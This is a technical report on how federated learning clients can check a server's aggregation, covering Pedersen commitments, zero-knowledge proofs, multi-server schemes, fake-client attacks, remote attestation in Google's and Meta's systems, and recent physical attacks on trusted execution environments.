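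Matching hashes also don't show that the server combined the updates correctly. In the four-client example, the server could drop the first client's update, send all four clients the same model, sign the model's hash and publish it in a log, and all the hashes would still match.

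## Checking the server's arithmetic

A client that knows everyone received the same model must still check whether that model is the correct average, without seeing the other clients' updates. Many verifiable aggregation schemes make this possible with commitments to the individual updates, from which anyone can compute a commitment to their sum.

### Commitments that add up

The usual kind is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number x, a client picks a random number r and publishes

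C = gˣ · hʳ

where g and h are fixed public numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo some fixed number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. *No Vandalism* (2024), a scheme aimed mainly at catching malicious clients, makes one such commitment for every parameter in an update. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, because gˣ · gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ, and likewise for h.

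A toy version works modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Hospital A commits to an update of 3 and hospital B to an update of 4.

| | Number | Randomness | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3 | 2 | 2³ · 3² = 72 | 3 |
| Hospital B | 4 | 5 | 2⁴ · 3⁵ = 3,888 | 1 |
| True sum | 7 | 7 | 2⁷ · 3⁷ = 279,936 | 3 |
| False sum | 8 | 7 | 2⁸ · 3⁷ = 559,872 | 6 |

The hospitals publish 3 and 1, whose product is 3. An honest server announces a sum of 7 and total randomness of 7, and anyone can check that these also give 3. A sum of 8 with the same randomness gives 6, so the check fails. The hospitals can send their randomness through secure aggregation along with their updates, so the server needs to learn only the two totals.

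Hospital A's commitment doesn't reveal its update. An update of 3 with randomness 2 produces a commitment of 3, but so does an update of 7 with randomness 7, or an update of 8 with randomness 0. For every possible update, some randomness produces the same commitment.

In a group this small, the server can exploit the same fact by announcing a sum of 8 with randomness 0. The check passes because 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. The server needs at most eleven tries to find that randomness, because the powers of 3 repeat after eleven steps. Real schemes prevent this by using groups too large to search. Lesaignoux and colleagues use one with about 2²²⁴ elements and estimate that breaking it would take about 2¹¹² steps, or more than 10³³. These schemes also require that nobody know which power of g equals h, since a server with that knowledge could pass the check with a false sum without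 searching.

Commitments would stop the server in the earlier four-client example from dropping the first update unnoticed. Measured in tenths, the updates are 8, 2, −1 and 3, and multiplying their commitments gives a commitment to their sum, 12. Without the first update the sum is 4, which doesn't match that commitment. To make it match, the server would have to leave the first client's commitment off the published list, and the client would see that it was missing.

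The drawback is the size of the commitments. A model with a million parameters needs a million commitments per client, which take up 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each. The update itself takes up 4 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

### Checks that rest on a secret

The first schemes for verifiable aggregation in federated learning, VerifyNet and VeriFL, date from 2020. Both use homomorphic hashes, which are fingerprints that combine in much the same way as commitments. In *VFL* (2020), clients instead treat the numbers the server returns as points on a curve and test the curve at a further point. The server can't forge a passing answer because it doesn't know where on the curve the points lie.

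Later schemes shrink the check to a single number. The clients share a secret list of multipliers, one for each parameter. Each client multiplies its parameters by these and adds up the results. For example, if three hospitals train a model with two parameters and the secret multipliers are 5 and 7, each hospital adds 5 times its first parameter to 7 times its second.

| | Update | Check value |
|---|---|---|
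| Hospital A | (1, 2) | 5 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 19 |
| Hospital B | (3, 0) | 5 × 3 + 7 × 0 = 15 |
| Hospital C | (−1, 1) | 5 × (−1) + 7 × 1 = 2 |
| Sum | (3, 3) | 36 |

The true sum, (3, 3), gives 5 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 36, which matches the total of the check values. If the server returns (4, 3), the clients get 41 and reject the sum. But a server that knows the multipliers can return (10, −2), because 50 − 14 is also 36.

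Liao and colleagues raise this objection against several schemes, including VERSA, in which every client holds the same secret list. If one careless or bribed client gives the list away, the server can forge results that every client will accept. Other researchers have published attacks on schemes of this generation. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2023 comment by Luo, Wang and Yan on problems in VERSA, and a 2024 paper by Wu and Zhang that broke VOSA, which splits the work between a server and a separate collector. Many of these designs come with a security proof, so a client's technical advisers should not rely on a proof alone and should check whether anyone has attacked a scheme since its publication.

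Liao and colleagues' scheme, EIFL, removes the need for secrecy. The server returns its result first, and the clients then derive the multipliers from a hash of that result. The server therefore has to fix its result before anyone knows the multipliers, and changing the result would change them. The clients still have to report their check values honestly. If the multipliers for a false sum of (4, 3) came out as 5 and 7, hospital A could help the server pass the check by reporting 24 instead of 19. Liao and colleagues assume that clients won't help the server this way, and cite earlier work showing that verification isn't feasible without that assumption.

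Rizzini and colleagues left VerifyNet, VFL and similar schemes out of their survey for two reasons. First, the check needs secret values that a trusted authority hands out at the start, so a regulator who didn't receive them can't run it, even afterwards on a complete record. Second, nothing ties the result to a declared set of admitted updates. Both objections matter to a client with a complaint. The client could give its secret to the regulator, but the regulator would then know that the client had been able to make up numbers that pass or fail the check as it liked. And a server that leaves out a hospital's update and correctly adds up the rest may still pass.

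### Proofs about numbers nobody reveals

Opening the combined commitment is enough to check a plain sum. A rule that excludes outliers is harder to check, because which updates it includes depends on comparisons between hidden numbers. For this the server needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

A small proof in the toy group shows how this is possible. Hospital A's commitment was 3, for an update of 3 with randomness 2. Suppose the server makes a fresh commitment to the same update with randomness 5, which comes to 12, and has to show that 3 and 12 hide the same number. Dividing one by the other cancels the update and leaves 4, which is 3³ modulo 23. So the server only has to show that it knows which power of 3 gives 4, and it can do so without naming the power:

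1. The server picks a secret random number, here 6, and publishes 3⁶, which is 16.
2. The checker sends a random challenge, here 5.
3. The server replies with 6 + 5 × 3 = 21, which is 10 because exponents wrap at 11.
4. The checker computes 3¹⁰ and 16 × 4⁵. Both are 8, so the checker accepts.

The random 6 keeps the reply from revealing the power. A server that didn't know the power could prepare an answer to only one challenge, so it would have a 1 in 11 chance of passing here and almost no chance in a real group. If the two commitments hid different numbers, the division would leave a power of 2, and in a group too large to search, the server couldn't find an exponent that worked.

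In practice, the server replaces the checker's challenge with a hash of the public statement and the server's first message. The proof is then a file that anyone can check, including an auditor years later. This answers the survey's first objection to VerifyNet, since checking the file requires no secret.

zkFL, described earlier, uses a proof of this kind, which a blockchain then checks. The cost is high, according to the figures that Rizzini and colleagues collected. For ResNet-50, an image network with about 24 million parameters, and 32 clients, the server needed 55 minutes to make a proof and the verifier 27 minutes to check it, in every round. A hundred rounds would take almost four days of proving alone. Each client also had to upload an extra 491 megabytes per round, which a hospital could manage but a phone could not. Addition itself is quick, so nearly all of this is the price of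 checking a sum without seeing the numbers.

Lesaignoux and colleagues extend the proof from the sum to the decision about whom to include. Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to every parameter and to the original length. These go on a bulletin board, a public record that nobody can alter afterwards. The server receives the updates themselves and then has to prove three things:

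- It computed correctly how closely each update points in the same direction as the sum of all of them. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
- For each client, it committed to a 1 if the similarity reached the declared threshold and to a 0 if it didn't.
- It multiplied each update by that 1 or 0, restored the original lengths, added the results and divided by the number of updates included.

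The person checking the proof independently lists the inputs, using all the validly signed commitments that reached the board before the deadline. A proof that skips one of them is invalid. The scheme therefore checks both which updates the server admitted and how it aggregated them, even when the aggregation rule filters updates, which most earlier schemes can't handle. Limiting the filter to operations simple enough to prove reduced accuracy only slightly. Under six kinds of attack by clients, the model was on average 2.7 percentage points less accurate than an unattacked one, compared with 1.8 for the same group's earlier filter, which would be impractical to prove.

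The scheme has two drawbacks for a client. The server sees every update in plain form, so the proofs protect against cheating but not snooping. The 1s and 0s also stay hidden, even from the clients they concern, because attackers could use them to learn how far they can go without being filtered out. A hospital with unusual patients could fall below the threshold in every round, receive a valid proof each time and never learn that its data contributed nothing to the model.

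This could easily happen in a variant that sets the threshold at the average similarity. If four honest hospitals have similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88, the average is 0.93 and the rule excludes two of them. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that the variant can exclude up to half of the honest clients, and they describe an additional test for rounds with nothing to exclude. Their accuracy experiments used a fixed threshold.

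### Servers that check one another

Much of the overhead of these proofs comes from having to convince people who trust nobody. Dividing the work among several servers reduces this overhead, but it requires assuming that the servers won't all collude.

In *PRoVeFL*, clients encrypt their updates with a joint key, so no server can decrypt anything without the others. Each server handles a share of the parameters and uses the encrypted data to compute what the combining rule needs, such as the distances between updates. The servers then decrypt these results together, but the results are masked by a random factor that no single server knows. Each server checks the others' results against commitments that the clients published. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption, and the round stops. The design supports several rules that resist hostile clients, including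 Krum and a mean that excludes extreme values.

One honest server is enough, so adding servers makes a conspiracy harder. If each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, two would both be corrupt 1% of the time and all four only 0.01%. Real servers are less independent, particularly if the same company hires all of them. Adding servers also makes the system more fragile, because every server has to take part in decryption. If each is available 99% of the time, all four are available only 96% of the time.

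The commitments in *PRoVeFL* have a weakness that Pedersen commitments avoid. A client publishes gˣ for each parameter x, with no randomness. A parameter rounded to 24 bits, for example, has only about 17 million possible values, so anyone could compute gˣ for all of them and look up the client's parameters in the resulting table. The paper argues that nobody can work back from gˣ to x, which is true only when x could be any number in an enormous range. The published design therefore seems to expose the updates it is meant to hide, although adding randomness to the commitments ought to fix this.

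Zhou's scheme uses two servers and the secret multipliers described above. Each server supplies half of the key that generates the multipliers, and neither knows the whole key. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to it. One part goes to a computation server, while a verification server generates the other from a key it shares with the client. The client splits its check value in the same way. Clients then download the model from the computation server and the check value from the verification server, so a server that tampers with one does not control the other.

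This works only if the two servers never cooperate. Zhou proposes choosing different cloud providers, or operators in different countries, and relying on their contracts and conflicting interests. In a hospital consortium, a contractor might run one server and a member the other. A phone's owner cannot tell whether two companies are cooperating, since one could pass its half of a key to the other in a single private message.

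The servers may not need to cooperate to forge a model. Every client holds the whole key, and a client that joins late gets half of it from each server. If the computation server could enrol a client of its own, it would receive the half of the key it lacks and could forge a model that passes everyone's check. Zhou's proof rules this out by assuming that clients don't collude with a server. Either server can also falsely claim that a client's message never arrived. The other server then leaves that client out too, and the check passes on the sum of the rest.

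### What checking costs

The table gives the largest case with published timings for each scheme. VerifBFL, also from the survey by Rizzini and colleagues, is a zero-knowledge system timed on a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits. The schemes were timed on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Scheme | Largest model timed | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
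|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | About 24 million parameters, 32 clients | 55 min | 27 min | 628 KB |
| VerifBFL | Small digit network, 5 clients | 2.2 s | 0.5 s | 35.4 Kb |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | 1 million parameters, 1,000 clients (estimate) | 30 min | 14 min | Hundreds of MB in smaller tests |
| *PRoVeFL* | 818,000 parameters | 1.1 s, including aggregation | Not timed | Not given |
| Zhou | 80,000 parameters, 1,000 clients | 0.03 s per client | 0.04 s per client | 8 bytes |

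Lesaignoux and colleagues got their times from a calculator for cryptographic operations. Their prototype made and checked proofs within minutes, but it can't have handled models of that size safely, because the numbers would overflow beyond a limit given in the paper. With the prototype's settings, that limit works out to about 7,400 parameters for 100 clients.

*PRoVeFL* counts the operations that verification takes per parameter and concludes that this count doesn't depend on the number of clients. For Krum, though, the protocol repeats the check for every pair of clients, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs. With 200 clients and only 100,000 parameters, Krum also required 26 gigabytes of communication.

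Zhou reports that clients work about seven times faster than in OPSA, a scheme that relies on protected hardware. The ratio is only a rough guide because the OPSA figures come from that scheme's own paper, which used a different machine. Zhou's own tests also show a gap with RVFL, an older scheme, that is too large for a difference in machines to explain. For 80,000 parameters, an RVFL client needed 105 seconds to prepare its check value and as long again to verify the result.

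None of these models is large by current standards. A hospital consortium training a modest image classifier overnight could tolerate the slower proofs. For bigger models, clients would have to accept the assumptions behind the multi-server schemes, use protected hardware, or settle for the planted signals of Qin and colleagues, which need less computation but test less.

### Fake clients

A valid proof does not show who supplied the updates. Suppose the server wants to learn one real hospital's update, so it invents the other three members of the cohort. In the toy group, the fake hospitals commit to zeros.

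| | Update | Randomness | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hospital | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake hospital 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fake hospital 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Fake hospital 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 18 |

The four commitments multiply to 432, which leaves a remainder of 18. The announced sum of 3 with randomness 10 also gives 18, so the check passes. The sum is correct, but it is also exactly the update that secure aggregation was supposed to hide. An auditor can't spot the zeros because the randomness that hides honest updates hides them too, and the first fake commitment is even identical to the real one.

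The real hospital might notice that the model moved by exactly a quarter of the hospital's own update. To avoid this, a careful server would use ordinary-looking fake updates and subtract them, as described earlier. The attack works just as well with 999 fake clients, and the larger cohort looks safer.

A server that controls how clients learn of one another can impersonate real clients, so it may not need to create fake ones. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a version of this attack in which the server gives each real client a false list of partners. The server holds those partners' secret keys, so it can remove the masks and read the updates.

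The problem lies in deciding who counts as a client, so better proofs can't solve it. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* describes a protocol for malicious servers in which the server commits to the list of clients' public keys before training, and clients check that the keys they receive are on it. The server also has to handle signed evidence of which clients took part. But the protocol assumes that the original registration was honest. If fake clients were on the list from the start, they would pass all the later checks.

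Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems they surveyed fully solves the problem. They suggest requiring a financial stake, limiting the number of participants, certifying identities or relying on the governance of a consortium. Consortium governance is realistic for hospitals, which can list one another's public keys in their contract and compare them by phone. When the clients are phones, someone has to certify millions of devices, and if the company running the server does this, its customers again have to trust the company. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest anonymous group signatures for clients that don't want to reveal when they take part, but these would make fake members even harder to notice if the server's operator issued the keys.

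### Other ways to cheat with a valid proof

A server can refuse an update before the proof begins, claim that it arrived late, had the wrong format or never came, and then prove that it correctly combined the rest. A public bulletin board makes this difficult if the server can't control who writes to it and the deadline is clear. Otherwise, the client needs a signed receipt to show that it sent the update in time.

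The weights are another weak point, because clients usually report their own numbers of training records. In the first example of three hospitals, the mean update was 0.04. If hospital A claims 9,000 records instead of 1,000, the mean becomes

(9,000 × 0.4 − 3,000 × 0.2 + 6,000 × 0.1) / 18,000 = 0.20

The model moves five times as far in the direction A prefers, and the server can still prove that it did the sum correctly. This is especially concerning when A leads the consortium and also runs the server. Committing to a dataset in advance stops a hospital from changing the number later, but doesn't show that the records are genuine.

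A correct sum can still include bad updates, because a hostile client can train on mislabelled data or make up an update without training. A client could in principle prove that its update came from the agreed training procedure. But Rizzini and colleagues cite times of 6 to 22 minutes to prove a single training step on a medium-sized image network, so a client that takes 100 steps before replying would need 10 to 37 hours per round. Even then, the training data could be false. If a model is found to contain a backdoor, a proof of the sum still helps an honest server by showing that the backdoor didn't come from an error in the addition.

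A server can also change the model after computing the correct average. For example, it might add a backdoor and pass it off as privacy noise. zkFDL and VerifBFL counter this with verifiable random functions, which produce random-looking numbers together with a proof that the server didn't choose them. Any other processing, such as momentum or compression, must be included in both the declared rule and the proof. The client then has to check that the model it received is the one the proof refers to. It can't check this if the proof covers only the average and the client receives a compressed version.

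## Checking which code the server ran

A client willing to trust the server's processor can check which program the processor is running, which takes less computation than using zero-knowledge proofs.

Checking which code the server ran requires a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks all other access to it, including by the operating system and the administrator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel offers SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

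### How remote attestation works

Secrecy alone wouldn't help a client, because the operator could load a dishonest program into the TEE. Remote attestation lets the client find out what is inside. Suppose three hospitals have agreed on an averaging program and published its source code. A typical check goes like this:

1. The processor hashes the first software that the TEE loads, its firmware. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the averaging program. These hashes are called measurements.
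2. The averaging program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. A hospital sends a random number as a challenge.
4. The TEE returns a signed report, or quote, that ties together the measurements, the program's public key and the random number. The signing key comes from a secret built into the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the chip is genuine.
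5. The hospital checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts its update with the program's public key.

If the operator swapped in a program that ignores hospital C, the last measurement would change and the hospitals would refuse to send anything. The random number shows that the quote is new. Without it, the operator could replay an old quote, perhaps from a version whose private key the operator had since stolen through a security hole.

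The measurements identify a binary, the file that the machine runs, but people read source code. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different binaries, because the compiler may insert details such as the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets a binary with the same hash. In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues propose running the compiler in a TEE instead, so that attestation links the source to the binary.

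Even when the hash matches, somebody still has to read the published code, because any bug in it will also be in the attested binary.

### Google's keyboard system

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google first used this approach in Gboard, to find new words for the keyboard's dictionary. The 2026 system that Daly and colleagues describe extends the approach to training the keyboard's language models. That system follows the design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).

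Phone owners couldn't verify what the old server did with their updates. Under the new system, phones send the training data itself, encrypted, to Google's servers, where TEEs compute the updates. This departs from the original idea of federated learning, but Daly and colleagues still use the name, under a definition they proposed in 2024 that depends on clients' control over their data rather than where the computation happens.

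The phone keeps control through an access policy, a file that lists everything the server may do with the upload. For model training, the policy contains the complete Python program and the expected measurements of the software that runs it, at four layers from the firmware up. Google publishes the policy in Rekor, a transparency log that an independent non-profit operates.

Before uploading, the phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which is a group of TEEs. The phone checks the key service's attestation and confirms that both the service's software and the access policy are in the log. It then encrypts its data and ties the encrypted data to the policy. When a TEE later asks to decrypt the data, the key service checks that TEE's measurements against the policy and refuses if they don't match. The approved program can share work with other TEEs after checking them in the same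 way. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) used the same key service for statistics in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. They explain that because the key service does these checks, the phone doesn't have to check every machine itself. The training machines don't need to be running when the phone uploads.

The phone may receive the encryption key through an intermediary, so it can't rely on a live challenge to show that the attestation is new. Instead, each key has an issue date and an expiry date, and the phone rejects expired keys.

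The key service also records what each program has released, because an operator who could run the same training many times could average away the noise that differential privacy relies on. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because it would then release the round-200 model again with different noise. Restarting the key service to wipe its records would also destroy the keys, leaving the uploads unreadable.

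The biggest gain for a phone's owner is that the server's promise to add noise can now be inspected. The example policy in Daly and colleagues' paper includes a program that stops with an error if the privacy loss exceeds a fixed limit. The new design also prevents some of the attacks described earlier, because the server no longer sends the phone a model to train and so can't tamper with that model to make an update more revealing. But even less of the training is visible from the phone than before, and if the protection fails, the operator gets the training data itself, not just an update computed from it.

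### What Google gained

Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds of training a Japanese language model, the old system received contributions from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The server never gave work to 20.5 million of the others, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. An honest server can thus leave out three-quarters of the available clients, so it is hard to infer anything from one phone not being selected.

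The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Encrypting and sending the data is quick, so phones rarely failed partway through.

Daly and colleagues measure privacy in zCDP, short for zero-concentrated differential privacy. A training procedure M has a privacy loss of at most ρ if, for every α greater than 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

D and D′ are again datasets that differ by one client. D_α, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and a larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one than the other. A smaller ρ means more privacy. For a single sum with bell-curve noise, ρ = C² / (2σ²), where C is the most one client can contribute and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

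An English model trained on the new system had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. For a single sum, reaching the lower ρ would take about 1.7 times as much noise relative to one client's contribution. With δ set at 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion to the (ε, δ) definition given earlier gives an ε of about 4.7 instead of 8.3. Google compared the models on groups of 3.5 million phones each and found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks, down from two months.

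The extra privacy came mostly from better scheduling. Once all the uploads are on the server, the program can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the old system used a phone up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart, while the new one used a phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart.

Stronger privacy also makes it harder to tell from the models whether the server left a client out. With Gaussian noise and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test can catch the omission at most about 30% of the time when ρ is 0.641, and at most about 16% of the time when ρ is 0.215, which is stronger privacy. The phone's owner therefore depends more on attestation as privacy gets stronger.

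Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model in 2026. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

### Limiting the damage if the hardware fails

According to Daly and colleagues, phones in Meta's PAPAYA training system still compute their own updates, and SGX protects only the step that combines them. Someone who broke into the TEE would find the updates, which can leak training data, but not the data itself.

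Eichner and colleagues criticised the PAPAYA training system for giving outsiders no way to verify it. Meta's later system for statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), lets phones verify it. The phone receives a quote from the TEE that will process its data and compares the program's hash with the one published alongside the source code. It also checks the program's public settings and confirms that the TEE produced the key-exchange data, which it then uses to set up an encrypted connection. This is closer to the hospital example than Google's system is, because the phone checks the machine that processes its data instead of relying on a key service to do so.

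In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a system at Google that combines TEEs with secure aggregation (*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*). Each phone encrypts its data so that the server can add up the encrypted values but decrypt only the total. Small committees of phones help decrypt that total, which includes privacy noise. A phone submits its data in a single message and doesn't have to stay online, a requirement that was a major drawback of earlier secure aggregation. Even someone who could read the TEE's memory wouldn't see an individual phone's data.

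The first use is for statistics about SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. Training a keyboard model is harder to fit into this scheme because it requires far more than addition. The extra layer also protects only secrecy. Clients still rely on attestation for assurance that the server ran the published protocol. If the hardware fails, individual data should stay hidden, but clients lose their evidence that the server computed the total honestly.

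### What an access policy leaves open

An access policy limits which programs can decrypt the data. It doesn't show that those programs are fair, or that the operator gave them all the data. The policy may also allow several versions of a program, and a phone can't determine from the policy which version ran.

In the earlier four-client example, suppose the published program averages whatever updates it receives, and a TEE runs exactly that program. The operator's ordinary software stores the encrypted uploads and passes them to the TEE, so the operator can hold back the first one. The program then correctly averages the other three, and the attestation is valid. Because the uploads are encrypted, the operator can't select them by their contents, but it could select them by other information, such as when they arrived.

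The operator can also add uploads of its own. Cheu and colleagues say that their key service doesn't prevent fake inputs, and they rely on differential privacy to protect real users. The noise it adds hides a phone's data even if every other phone in the cohort is fake. But differential privacy doesn't stop the fake phones from affecting the model. If half the uploads came from the operator, it could strongly influence which words the keyboard suggests.

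Some of the program's inputs never appear in the log. Daly and colleagues let the operator load additional information while the program runs, such as settings or a secret procedure for preparing each user's data. In Eichner and colleagues' design, this can include the model from which training starts. An auditor can see where the program uses these inputs and conclude that the privacy guarantee holds whatever they contain. But that guarantee does not cover fairness. A secret procedure could discard everything typed in one dialect, and a starting model could already contain a backdoor, without breaking the guarantee. The published code still shows that a secret input exists, so an auditor knows what to ask for.

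Like a proof of the average, attestation doesn't cover changes the operator later makes to the model on ordinary servers. To connect the finished model on the phone to the training program, someone would need a signed hash of the released model and evidence for every later change.

The phone runs all its checks before it uploads the data, so they can show the owner what might happen to the data but not whether the program ever used it.

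### Who checks the phone's checks?

As with transparency logs, the phone's owner depends on a Google-written app to carry out the checks. Google also signs the server's software and access policies as trustworthy.

Eichner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Google publishes the source code for the phone's checks, but companies build that code into apps that may be proprietary or that outsiders can't reproduce from source. An expert can still examine the installed app, and phones can keep a local record of the attestations they accepted. Google has published instructions for inspecting these records. One careful researcher could help everyone, because the log lets anyone see all the policies that a properly working app would accept.

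The design also lets phones require a second signature from an independent auditor. As of March 2025, when Eichner and colleagues last revised their paper, Google's production system didn't use this option. Using it would be a considerable improvement, particularly if the auditor also examined the app.

Outside auditors have examined related Google products. The most extensive public report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), covers a service that runs AI models for phones on Google's servers. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, and ten of its consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 on the public report. They reviewed the overall architecture, the encrypted connections and the log, among other components. The phone apps and the platform based on AMD SEV-SNP were out of scope.

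The auditors concluded that the service protects users well against malicious insiders, and that users' data is safe from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. Google designed the chips that run the models, and a central Google service vouches for the other machines, so the company can always access the data. The auditors considered this unavoidable with present technology. They also found that, under some conditions, timing differences might reveal which user sent a request. Google replied that the traffic from many simultaneous users makes this difficult.

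The conclusion doesn't apply directly to the keyboard. The keyboard system can run on processors from AMD, a separate company, so Google would need AMD's help or a flaw in the chip to fake an attestation. But the audit didn't cover the AMD platform or the app, the parts that matter most for the keyboard.

NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for processing sensitive data, and found no major vulnerabilities in the version that uses Intel's TDX. An earlier NCC Group review of the product excluded attacks by people with physical access to the processor and side channels, which leak information indirectly through things such as timing. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes how Google has worked with Intel to strengthen TDX. This work may well remove flaws, but a client that distrusts Google can't treat it as an independent check.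 None of these reviews covers the system that trains the keyboard's models.

### Cheap attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on TEEs, all using a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The attacks exploit how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can spot patterns. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires hardware changes.

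*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and yielded a key for forging SGX quotes. Intel's verification software accepted the forgeries. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says this attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek notes that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to newer machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

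| Attack | Reported cost | Hardware | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key for forging attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | A key for forging Intel attestations, and secret keys from a program on an AMD machine |

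Someone with a forged attestation can run any program on an unprotected machine and present it as the approved program in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues did this with a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. A client that followed all five steps of the hospital example would have accepted the result.

Other attacks don't require physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation key in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. With it, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. A client can't protect itself by requiring the latest security updates, but it could refuse attestations from that generation of chip. According to Shen and Qin, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. Tom's Hardware reports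 in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* that another attack, Fabricked, lets a dishonest cloud company read protected memory and forge AMD attestations.

Manufacturers and cloud companies can fix many software flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include an AMD flaw, discovered by Google and published in February 2025, that let someone with full administrative control of a machine compromise a protected virtual machine on it. Google said it had applied fixes and knew of no exploitation. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a fix for another SEV-SNP vulnerability in April 2026. But fixes by the operator are less reassuring to a client that suspects the operator, since the operator has administrative control of its machines and decides when to update them.

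### When the suspect owns the machine

The chip makers don't promise to protect a TEE from someone who can tamper with the machine. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that such attacks fell outside what its memory encryption was meant to prevent, and that it didn't plan to list them as a vulnerability. But it recommended a setting on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures.

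This position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is much less helpful to a federated learning client that suspects the server's owner, because the owner can open the machine, attach equipment and take as long as it likes.

Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their threat model, partly because the attacks require "a very high degree of sophistication" and partly because there was no known remedy. Chuang and colleagues have since shown that a hobbyist could carry one out. There is still no known remedy for machines already in use. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in its current processors with an update.

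Google's security argument assumes that Google and AMD don't collude. If AMD's hardware works as promised, Google can't cheat unnoticed, and if Google is honest, a flaw in AMD's hardware does little harm. Physical attacks weaken this argument because an operator that owns the machine might break the hardware's protection without the manufacturer's help. Cheu and colleagues state the assumption openly and, like Daly and colleagues, acknowledge that TEEs have limitations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) likewise makes its privacy claims "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

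Google protects its data centres with custom motherboards that resist physical attacks and tamper-resistant chips that identify each machine, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. These measures make it harder for a technician or an intruder to tamper with a server. They couldn't stop Google itself from doing so, though no evidence suggests that it has.

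A guarded data centre also doesn't help if the client accepts an attestation from any genuine chip. The operator could buy one server, extract its key, and use that key to vouch for unprotected machines elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places, or verify that the hardware is in a trusted cloud. Intel says that platform owners can use certificates to identify the machines they control. This restriction defeats the attack, but if the suspected operator owns the data centre, it only confirms that the operator has the machine.

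Hospitals, unlike Gboard users, can avoid much of this problem by choosing who has the hardware. If a contractor coordinates the training, the hospitals could require it to use TEEs at an unrelated cloud company, and could accept attestations only from that company's processors. The contractor would then need the cloud company's help to attach a device to the memory. The contractor could still withhold updates or supply fake ones. The hospitals would also have to decide whether the law allows them to upload encrypted patient records or only updates.

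The list of processors also matters in a dispute. Suppose a hospital produces a quote showing that the contractor ran an unapproved program. If quotes from any genuine chip are accepted, the hospital could have forged this one with a key from its own server. Requiring the quote to come from one of the cloud company's processors would make forgery much harder for either side.

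## Keeping a record that shows who broke the rules

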